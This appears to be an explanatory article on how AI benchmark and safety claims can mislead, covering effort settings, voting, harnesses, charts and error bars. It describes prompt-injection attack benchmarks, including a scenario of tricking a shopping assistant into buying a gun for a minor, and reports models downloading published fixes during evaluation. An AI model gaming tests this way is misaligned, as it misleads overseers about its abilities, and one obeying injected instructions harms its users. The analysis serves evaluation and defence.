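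The next release, Grok 4.7, was trained jointly by SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor listed Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort and Grok 4.6 at high effort. Grok 4.7 led by 46.3% to 40.4%, but a reader can't tell how much of that gain came from the new model and how much from the extra effort. On DeepSWE, Cursor used high effort for both models, and Grok 4.7 led by 71.0% to 65.2%.

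### More attempts, and votes between them

Developers usually report one attempt per task, but Google reported pass@8 on a test of quantum physics when it launched Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Meta reported pass@5 on a set of visual puzzles. Both companies gave every model the same number of attempts, so the comparisons were fair. However, such a score is useful only to customers who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

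Averaging over several attempts still gives a one-attempt score, but measures it more precisely. Meta did this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaging 15 attempts per task.

Majority voting is a third way to use repeated attempts. The model answers the same question many times, and its most common answer becomes the final one. Nobody needs to know the right answer in advance, so a customer could do this too, at many times the cost.

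Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be its final one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. With three votes it is right 64.8% of the time, and with 64 votes about 95% (if a coin toss settles ties). If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, 64 votes reduce its chance to about 5%. Voting works especially well on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with far less than half the votes.

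This technique caused a public dispute in February 2025, when xAI announced Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) included a chart showing the model at 93.3% on that year's AIME. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, that score came from a vote among 64 answers. With one attempt, Grok 3 scored 77.3%, below the 86.6% that OpenAI's o3-mini scored at high effort.

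An OpenAI employee complained that xAI had left out o3-mini's own 64-vote score. LatestLY reported that Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the allegations "Completely Wrong" and replied that xAI had used the same method as OpenAI. OpenAI had published similar charts, but to compare its own models with each other. That precedent makes voting scores normal to report, but it doesn't justify giving one company's model 64 votes and another's a single attempt.

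xAI could have made a good case without the votes. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the smaller Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort in its usual mode on three tests, including the previous year's AIME.

### Parallel agents and tools

Some products go further than voting and have several copies of a model work on a problem together. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) reported a score of 58% on Humanity's Last Exam in a "contemplating" mode, in which several agents propose solutions, refine them and combine the results. The same model scored 39.9% in its ordinary "thinking" mode when Artificial Analysis tested it, according to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article.

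The 18-point gap could have at least three causes, because the mode, the tester and probably the tools all changed. The website HackerMouse describes the 58% as a score with tools and up to 16 agents, and a developer guide from Lushbinary puts the score without tools at 50.2%. If both are right, tools account for about 8 points, and the parallel agents and the change of tester together account for about 10. The mode seems to matter more than a new version of the model, since two later versions scored 45% and 44% when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them.

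The mode also changes who wins, even when all the models are compared in similar modes. In Artificial Analysis's ordinary-mode tests, Muse Spark scored below Gemini 3.1 Pro (44.7%) and GPT-5.4 (41.6%). In Lushbinary's figures for the most intensive modes, without tools, it scored above Google's Deep Think (48.4%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (43.9%).

Grok 4's scores on the same exam separate the two effects more clearly. Scientific American reported in July 2025 that the model scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with tools and several agents. The last score is for a product that cost $300 a month, while the regular subscription cost $30. Meta says its own parallel mode is about as fast as having a single agent think for longer, but every agent still uses tokens.

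A more powerful mode can make a model look less safe. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that Muse Spark scored 89.1 in its ordinary mode and 82.5 in its contemplating mode on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 therefore shrank from 6.7 points to 0.1. Its rate of refusing dangerous biology questions fell from 98.0% to 95.4%, level with Opus 4.6. On a test of laboratory protocols, the contemplating mode moved it from behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to ahead of it. On a test of molecular biology, its score fell slightly despite the extra computing.

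Whether using a tool is fair depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* objected to xAI's use of a Python tool on the AIME and another competition because people are meant to do both by hand. Giving every model the same tool can also be unfair. For a test of locating items in screenshots, Meta tried to give each model the tool that helped it most: an image cropper for Muse Spark and Gemini, and a Python interpreter for GPT.

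Internet access is also a tool, and it can let a model look up the solution to a programming problem instead of working it out. When Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han, whose study of harnesses appears below, first ran DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, the models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts.

### Limits on tokens, time and memory

A model that runs out of tokens or time fails the task even if it was close to solving it. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench gave every task in version 4.0 an eight-hour limit so that timeouts would rarely decide the result. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its limit on output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, while Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. The maintainers said that turning on a setting that allows longer outputs, which they had left off, might have helped Sonnet 5.

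Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes two ways that memory and processing power can affect a score. When Anthropic's engineers raised the limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to three times the recommended amount, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores barely changed because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. When they removed the limits altogether, scores rose by almost 4 more points because models could now use methods that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install many software packages, which uses up the memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and never reach the limit, so tight limits favour models that use less memory.

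On SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead below 3 points on such tests unless the setups are documented and match.

Labs sometimes leave out part of a test because their infrastructure can't run it. For this reason, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its 2025 models, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The 23 missing problems are 4.6% of the test, which is larger than many of the leads in comparison tables.

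### The harness

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) showed early on how much the software around a model can affect its score. GPT-4 Turbo attempted 300 software repairs, first through an ordinary command line and then through commands designed for language models. These included a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time and an editor that rejects invalid code. The share it solved rose from 7.3% to 18.0%.

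That headline figure somewhat overstates the effect of the new commands, because the 18.0% run also included a worked demonstration in the prompt and the 7.3% run did not. The gain was 7.0 points when both runs had a demonstration and 9.0 points when neither did. Adding a tool could also lower the score. The model got 12.0% with a search command that showed results one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no search command.

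Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters now. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between similarly capable models. The paper proposes testing every model in every harness and dividing the variation in scores into three parts: the average effect of the model, the average effect of the harness, and the interaction, which is how much the effect of a harness differs between models. Rankings are trustworthy only if the model's part is large compared with the interaction.

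Their best example comes from SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard harness, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. They also cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialised software harness and 34% in a general-purpose one.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) estimate a smaller effect because they also measured how much results vary between repeated runs of the same setup. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the very simple mini-SWE-agent) on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently best. On the larger set of 445 tasks,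 they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't resume replies that had hit the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Zhang and colleagues worry about such interactions between model and harness, which nobody could have predicted from another model's results.

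Two other studies from 2026 also found large differences between harnesses. *OfficePrism* tested ten models on business tasks in five harnesses, and a model's best and worst scores typically differed by 8.6 points and at most by 15.4. In *When Agents Fail*, a DeepSeek model beat a MiniMax model in OpenAI's Codex harness and lost to it in OpenCode. Chance probably explains part of this. The best and worst of five scores will differ even if the harness has no effect, and *When Agents Fail* used only 45 tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that single runs of an unchanged setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

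The evidence conflicts less than it appears to. Liu and Han compared mature products that already worked well with most models, while some of the largest gaps arose when the harness was poorly connected to the test. In one experiment they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. The answer also depends on the models being compared. In another study they cite, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses and by 16.8 points across twelve models. But the models in a launch table are often only a few points apart, so even a modest harness effect can change their order.

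Training can make a model depend on a particular harness. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. Grok 4.6's first place on CursorBench therefore calls for caution, because SpaceXAI trained the model partly on data from Cursor users and Cursor ran the test in its own harness. The result is a good guide for Cursor's customers but a weaker one for everyone else.

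### Three fair rules, three winners

A tester can make a comparison fair by giving every model the same settings, spending the same amount on each, or letting each perform at its best. These three rules can produce different winners.

Heron and Kestrel, the two invented models from earlier, are competing to repair the 100 faulty programs in Mend. A third company now offers a cheap model called Wren. An independent tester runs all three models enough times to be confident that the differences aren't due to chance.

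| Rule | Heron | Kestrel | Wren |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings: one simple harness, one attempt, 100,000 tokens | **56%** | 53% | 47% |
| Same cost: $2 per task | 62% | 58% | **64%** |
| Each at its best, with the cost per task | 62% ($2) | **68%** ($9) | 64% ($2) |

Heron wins under identical settings. Wren wins with a budget of $2 per task, because it can make four attempts and submit the repair that passes the most of its own checks. The same budget gives Heron one attempt at its highest effort and limits Kestrel to medium effort. Kestrel wins with no spending limit, because it has a multi-agent mode that costs $9 per task, so all three companies could truthfully advertise first place.

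The same-settings rule suits researchers who want to know which model does better under identical conditions. For *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, for example, Vals AI ran the leading models in one harness and found the top three within 2 points of each other, with Opus 5.5 at 87.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.8%. But a shared harness may suit one model better than another, and equal limits aren't always equal in practice. Yang and colleagues note that token counts aren't directly comparable because models divide text differently. According to Epoch AI, some harnesses also adjust reasoning effort automatically, in a way testers can't control.

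A customer with a fixed budget needs the same-cost rule. This rule would have made Muse Spark look better in April 2026, when it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index using about 59 million tokens, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53 using about 158 million. The price per token isn't enough to apply the rule, because models use different numbers of tokens and the harness also affects the cost. Liu and Han found that, for the same model and tasks, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest in some cases and three to four times as much in another. Cost per task is a better measure, and Artificial Analysis publishes it for its index, where Grok 4.6 at xhigh cost $4.68 per task. But the ranking can change whenever a company changes its prices.

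Letting each model perform at its best shows the most it can do. This matters when a single success is very valuable, or when judging how dangerous a model could be, since a determined attacker will use more than medium effort. It matters less for most customers. If the tester gives all 100 Mend tasks to Kestrel instead of Wren, the bill rises from $200 to $900 for four more repairs, or $175 per extra repair. The rule is also the hardest to apply honestly, because the tester must search as hard for a competitor's best settings as the developer did for its own model's.

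xAI's chart for Grok 3 satisfied none of these rules, since Grok got 64 answers per question and o3-mini got one. SpaceXAI's charts for Grok 4.6 mostly don't satisfy them either, but the mismatch there works against the company that drew them up. A reader can therefore trust the wins in those charts more than the losses.

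## How do metrics, charts and chance shape an apparent lead?

Even when two models run in the same harness with the same settings, the developer still has to combine thousands of results into one number, chart it and decide whether the difference is worth advertising. Each step can make a lead look larger or smaller than it is.

### One attack chart, several true headlines

*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's launch post of November 2025, claimed that the model was "harder to trick with prompt injection than any other frontier model". A prompt injection is a malicious instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Anthropic supported the claim with a chart of attack success rates, the share of test scenarios in which an attacker succeeds at least once in k attempts. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) transcribed the chart's values in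 *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

The security firm Gray Swan built the benchmark and ran the test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 44 scenarios. In one, attackers try to make a shopping assistant buy a gun even though it knows its user is 14. The attacks come from a public competition, and Gray Swan selected ones that had worked against several models, so an ordinary attacker would probably do worse.

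Opus 4.5 has the lowest rate in every column, which supports Anthropic's ranking. The size of its lead depends on the measure, and a marketing department could truthfully use any of the following figures. With one attempt, attackers broke Gemini 3 Pro 2.7 times as often as Opus 4.5. With 100 attempts, they broke it 1.5 times as often, but the gap in percentage points grew from 7.8 to 29.0. All 100 attempts failed in 37.0% of scenarios for Opus 4.5 and 8.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, a 4.6-fold advantage for Opus 4.5.

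Willison accepted that Opus 4.5 did better than its competitors but cared more about the absolute rates. One attack in twenty still worked, and an attacker with ten tries succeeded a third of the time. Willison concluded that application developers should assume that a motivated attacker will get through. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim, since even the model that is hardest to trick can be tricked often.

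A reader can't calculate one column from another. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, then by the formula for repeated attempts, 100 attempts would break Opus 4.5 in about 99% of scenarios, but Gray Swan measured 63.0%. The likely explanation, as with retries on capability tests, is that difficulty varies greatly between scenarios. If 37% of scenarios resisted every attack and each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success, the expected rates would be 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%, almost exactly the measured ones. Other mixtures would fit too, and 1,000 attempts might well break some of the scenarios that 100 attempts didn't.

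Anthropic deserves some credit for the chart's design. The bars for 1, 10 and 100 attempts are nested, so the full height of each bar is the rate at 100 attempts. The most visible comparison is therefore between 63% for Anthropic's model, its worst figure, and 92% for the competitor. If the company had printed only the rates for one attempt, readers would have seen a 2.7-fold advantage and a reassuring 4.7% for Anthropic's model.

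### Percentages of what?

The same choice between relative and absolute figures arises in almost every comparison. In the earlier invented example, hidden instructions succeeded against Heron in 8% of tasks and against Kestrel in 12%. Northgate could advertise that a third fewer attacks succeed against Heron, that its rate is 4 percentage points lower, or that it resists 92% of attacks compared with 88% for Kestrel, an improvement of about 5%.

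Ratios between scores look most impressive when the scores are low. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, its launch page of July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, was "three times as high as the next-best model". ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the score as 30.2%, so the next-best model must have scored about 10%. That is still a big lead, but no model could triple a competitor's score of 40%, because the maximum is 100%. Near the top of the scale, a gain looks more impressive as a reduction in errors. For example, a rise from 98% to 99% halves the errors. Anthropic reported gains over the previous model in percentage points for its internal tests of organic chemistry (10.2) and proteins (7.7). Readers need the original scores to judge both relative figures and percentage-point gains.

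Sometimes it's unclear whether a gain is relative or in percentage points. A customer quoted on the same page found that Opus 5 beat its predecessor "by 8%". If the old score was 50%, the new one could be 54% (a relative gain) or 58% (a gain in percentage points). VentureBeat noted that Google published only relative improvements in its safety results for Gemini 3.

An average can also hide the cases a buyer should worry about. In Zou and colleagues' competition, attackers succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall. The rate was 5.7% when they addressed the model directly and 27.1% when they hid the instruction in other material. It was 36.8% when the hidden instruction was meant to trigger a forbidden action, such as an illicit payment. A company whose AI agent reads incoming email and can spend money should plan for the 36.8% rate.

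Attack success rates also depend on the denominator. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in its browser extension against an attacker who had 100 attempts in each environment, and reported a success rate of 1.4% with its newest safeguards. Gray Swan's chart shows 63.0% for the same model, also at 100 attempts. The attacks and safeguards differed, but so did the method of counting. Anthropic divided the successes by the number of attacks the model encountered, while Gray Swan counted a scenario as lost after a single success. If an attacker makes 100 attempts on each of ten websites and 14 succeed in total, the success rate per attempt is 1.4%, but the rate per site is 100% if every site has at least one success. Anthropic had a sensible reason for its choice, because models navigate differently and so encounter different numbers of attacks. But comparing its 1.4% with a competitor's rate per scenario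 would be badly misleading.

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" also has an unusual denominator. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. Suppose Heron answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Kestrel answers 40 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 36, so its rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Kestrel looks more trustworthy although it gives twice as many wrong answers. The rate is a reasonable measure of how often a model answers anyway when it doesn't know something, but users can't tell from it how many false statements to expect.

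### Bars, axes and bold type

The most famous chart errors in this field came from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. The data visualisation website FlowingData (2025) pointed out that in a chart of coding scores, the bar for 52.8% was taller than the bars for 69.1% and 30.8%, which were the same height. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* explains that the 52.8% was GPT-5's score and the 69.1% was the older o3's, so the error flattered the new model. In another chart, on deception, a bar labelled 50.0% was shorter than one labelled 47.4%.

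Carelessness is a better explanation than deceit, at least for the deception chart. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI's corrected version gave GPT-5 a deception rate of 16.5%, which matched the original bar. The wrong label had made GPT-5 look three times worse than it was. Anyone can spot such errors by comparing the bars with their labels.

A chart with correct labels can still mislead. If the vertical axis starts at 70% instead of zero, a bar for 75.4% is 46% taller than a bar for 73.7%, although the score is only 2.3% higher. Sometimes the axis has to start above zero to make a difference visible, but then the chart should include error bars to show how uncertain each score is.

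Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5 instead plots performance against cost, with a point for each effort setting. This avoids some of the problems with mismatched effort, since a customer can compare models at the same price. But according to a footnote to the chart for Frontier-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the older Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safety filter stopped Opus 5 or Claude Fable 5. Both curves therefore include some work by Opus 4.8, which scored less than half as much as Opus 5. Anthropic expected its filters for cyberattacks to intervene about 85% less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. If the benchmark's tasks triggered those filters, the substitution probably lowered Fable 5's score more, and part of Opus 5's lead over it is due to the filters. Like the zeros that Anthropic gave for blocked tasks on other tests, the substitution makes the chart a comparison of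 products rather than of the underlying models.

Developers can also change a chart after publishing it. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, complained on his personal blog that Anthropic had replaced its chart of cost and performance for Claude Sonnet 5. The cost axis ended at around $10 on the old chart and at $50 on the new one, which made Sonnet 5 look considerably better. Schmalbach called this tampering with evidence. That seems too strong, because Anthropic gave a reason in its changelog and the new chart may be more accurate. But Schmalbach was right that Anthropic should have published both charts with their data and a dated correction.

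Bold type can suggest a lead that isn't there. In the model card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic put the best score in each column in bold and warned that this "does not take into account the margin of error". In one table, Opus 4.5 refused 97.35% of malicious coding requests when given extra safety instructions, and Haiku 4.5 refused 96.73%. The percentages fit a test with 490 trials, in which case Opus 4.5 refused three more times than Haiku 4.5.

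### How much of a lead could be luck?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A different sample would have produced a different score, and the standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. When each task is passed or failed, and a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is a 95% confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true score on the full pool.

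Two of the DeepSWE scores from September 2026 are Meta's 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3 and Google's 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a lead of 1.7 points for Meta. If the benchmark had 500 tasks and each model attempted each task once, the standard errors would be 1.93 and 1.97 points, and the lead would amount to eight or nine tasks.

If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or √(1.93² + 1.97²) = 2.75 points. The 95% interval for the lead runs from −3.7 to +7.1 points, so the data are consistent with a clear win for either Muse Spark or Gemini. It would take about 5,000 tasks to distinguish a lead of this size from zero. DeepSWE has 113, and with one attempt at each, the interval would extend about 11 points either side of the lead.

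Comparing the models task by task gives a more precise answer. Both models usually solve the easy tasks and fail the hardest, and those tasks say nothing about which is better. Miller's paired method calculates the difference between the two models' scores on each task, then the standard error of those differences:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results, which is high when they tend to solve the same tasks. The higher r is, the less the gap between their scores depends on which tasks happened to be chosen.

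| Tasks on which exactly one of the two models succeeds | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the 1.7-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 190 of 500 (r = 0, no relation) | 2.75 points | −3.7 to +7.1 |
| 95 of 500 (r = 0.5) | 1.95 points | −2.1 to +5.5 |
| 50 of 500 | 1.41 points | −1.1 to +4.5 |
| 15 of 500 | 0.77 points | +0.2 to +3.2 |

In this example the lead would be statistically significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 20 tasks. That seems unlikely for two models from different companies, each of which fails about 125. So pairing helps a lot, but probably not enough to make this lead significant. Pairing also requires the results for each task, whereas anyone can calculate the first row from the two published scores.

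These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but they often aren't. DROP, a reading comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several questions wrong. Clustered standard errors allow for this by taking each pair of questions in the same group, multiplying their deviations from the mean, and adding the products. When Miller did this for Anthropic's models on DROP, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, but rose by only a tenth on another reading test with smaller groups. Repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent either, so five attempts at each of 500 tasks do not amount to 2,500 independent tasks.

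According to *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for calculating error bars, researchers still mostly report scores without them, even though every method in the software is decades old. Published error bars may also be too short. A 2026 study by Messing found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The true ones would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

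Error bars also need labels, because some authors draw one standard error on each side and others draw a 95% interval, which is about twice as long. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* recommends the 95% interval as the default. Epoch AI publishes intervals for its index of general ability. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the index, with an interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval of 159.0 to 164.9. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equal, because a paired comparison can still find a difference. But here the 0.8-point gap is much smaller than either interval.

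Small safety tests need the most caution. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on computer use against an attacker that adapted over 200 attempts. The attacker's success rates at 200 attempts, such as 14.3%, 85.7% and 92.9%, are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking appeared to become less safe with Anthropic's safeguards on, but the rise from 85.7% to 92.9% is probably just one extra scenario. For Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, the rate was 0.0%, and Anthropic wrote that it had "fully saturated this benchmark". But a model that fails in 19% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 14.

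The November attack chart provides stronger evidence, at least for the main comparison. If each rate is based on 44 scenarios, the 29-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro at 100 attempts is about 3.5 standard errors, even without pairing. The 9.4-point gap between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is less than one standard error.

### The luckiest of ten

A developer can also create an apparent lead unintentionally by publishing the best of several scores. Suppose a company trains ten equally good variants of a model, tests them all and publishes the highest score. If the errors in the ten scores are independent and normally distributed, the published score will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high. On the 500-task benchmark, that is roughly 3 points, nearly twice the lead in the example. A competitor with an equally good model and only one score to report would come first only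 one time in eleven.

This calculation assumes that the variants' errors are independent. In practice, the variants attempt the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all ten scores together. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the expected gain falls to about 1.1 standard errors, or 2 points. The gain also grows slowly with the number of variants. Meta privately tested 27 on Chatbot Arena, and if their errors were independent, the expected gain would be about 2 standard errors.

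The same thing happens when a developer picks the best of several prompts, harnesses or effort settings. This is a good way to choose a product, but the winning score tends to overstate how well the product will do. Testing the winner again on new tasks removes this bias, because the luck of the first test doesn't carry over.

Readers make a similar mistake when they search a large table for significant differences. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ significantly at the usual 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) therefore extends Miller's paired method to test many models at once.

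### These tasks, or all tasks like them?

Whether the choice of tasks should count as luck depends on what the developer claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

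For benchmark accuracy, the only source of chance is that a model may answer the same question differently each time, and more attempts reduce this uncertainty towards zero. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions were chosen, and more attempts can't remove that uncertainty. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one attempt per question, two attempts reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four reduce it by half, but even unlimited attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds. So a developer could establish that its model is better on 500 particular tasks and still not know whether it is better at software engineering in general.

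Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading AI models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a collection of reasoning tasks and a multilingual knowledge test. They compared simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences. Here, these statistical models use all the answers together to estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty.

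The estimated accuracies stayed nearly the same, but their uncertainty changed. The usual formula gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals for generalized accuracy were valid, but the mixed models produced narrower ones. Some pairs of AI systems differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its model beat a competitor's on GPQA-Diamond without having shown that it was better at such questions in general.

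The mixed models also showed differences that an average hides. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of AI systems averaged about 83%. On the task that used small tables of data, the systems answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task that asked whether arguments were logically valid, they were more likely to give different answers to the same question, which would matter to a customer who needs the same answer every time.

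The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* points out that a mixed model of this sort uses one figure for how closely related the questions within a group are, even if some groups are much more repetitive than others. Miller's clustered formula takes this directly from the data. Any reasonable error bar would improve most comparison tables, so the choice between the two methods is a refinement.

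### First on average

A lead that is unlikely to be due to chance can still come from a small part of the test. Suppose Heron beats Kestrel by 20 points in one subject and loses by 1 point in each of the other nine. Heron's average across the ten subjects is still 1.1 points higher.

Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), measured how common such fragile leads are. Oh took ten public leaderboards that cover language, vision, speech, video, tables of data and time series, selected the top models on each (usually 20) and compared every pair. The model with the higher average had to pass three tests:

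- Its average lead had to be more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its leads across the tasks.
- It had to win on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the ranking had to require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

Oh called a lead fragile if it failed any of these tests. Heron's lead fails all three. The share of fragile leads ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on a time-series leaderboard, and averaged 54%. The two leaderboards for language models were among the more stable, at 39% and 44%. On MMLU, fragile leads were most common among the top ten models, the models most likely to feature in launch announcements. The rate was about the same with 7 subjects as with all 57.

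The choice of metric affected how many leads were fragile. Two of the ten leaderboards ranked the same forecasting models on the same data, but one averaged the size of the errors and the other averaged their squares, which gives a few very large errors much more weight. The share of fragile leads was 62% with the first metric and 75% with the second.

The exact percentages depend on Oh's thresholds. Oh argues that the three tests detect different weaknesses, but the third flagged most of the fragile leads. On the leaderboard with squared errors, it alone accounts for all of the 75%. A more lenient cut-off would lower the rates, though on MMLU the overall rate stayed above 30% when Oh varied any single threshold. A fragile lead isn't necessarily false. Many of the pairs on MMLU differed significantly by a standard statistical test, and a customer with a broad mix of tasks may reasonably want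 the model with the best average.

Oh accepts that averages are useful for choosing a model but objects to how people describe them. It would be accurate to write "ranks first on this benchmark" and give the share of tasks won, whereas "state of the art" suggests a broad superiority that nobody has tested. Authors could make this change without running new experiments. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.5 as "the best model in the world for coding, agents, and computer use", which is too broad a claim for a table of averages to support.

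## Can a developer's claim to be safer than its rivals be trusted?

A developer can show that its model is safer than a competitor's only by putting both through the same test, but most safety results in model cards include no competitor. When developers do test competitors' models, they often use tests they wrote themselves. Outside rankings are better evidence, but the firm that produces many of them also sells its services to the developers it ranks.

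### Who compares safety with whom

Anthropic compares its models with competitors' more often than most developers do, but still not very often. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model with those of OpenAI, Google and Meta on one benchmark of prompt injection (hidden malicious instructions). The card's tables on eating disorders, elections, social bias, malicious coding, malicious computer use and influence campaigns list only Claude models. Its tests against attackers that adapt to their target also cover only Claude models, although Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

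OpenAI mostly compares its models with its own earlier ones. The launch post for GPT-6 Astra is a partial exception, since it gives Claude Fable 5.1's failure rate on an internal test of safe computer use. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 got through. Anthropic reports that a single attack on Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, or once in 500, but the companies used different attacks, so the two rates can't show which model is safer.

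Google DeepMind tends to report only the change from its previous model. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted by MIT, notes that the policy test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, lack absolute numbers. The 2026 cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash follow the same pattern. Meta named competitors in its safety tests of Muse Spark, while xAI gave no competitor's scores for Grok 4.20's hacking test.

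Some of these gaps have an innocent explanation. To test a competitor's safeguards, a company has to attack the competitor's product, which the terms of service may forbid.

### Why ability is easier to compare

A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing every request, so the rate means little without a second figure for legitimate requests. Anthropic tested its models in Claude Code on 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, running each request ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests, the highest rate of the four models in the table, but helped with only 91.6% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 89.0% and helped with 99.8%. Sonnet 5's lead on refusals equals about two prompts, and most programmers would surely prefer Opus 5.

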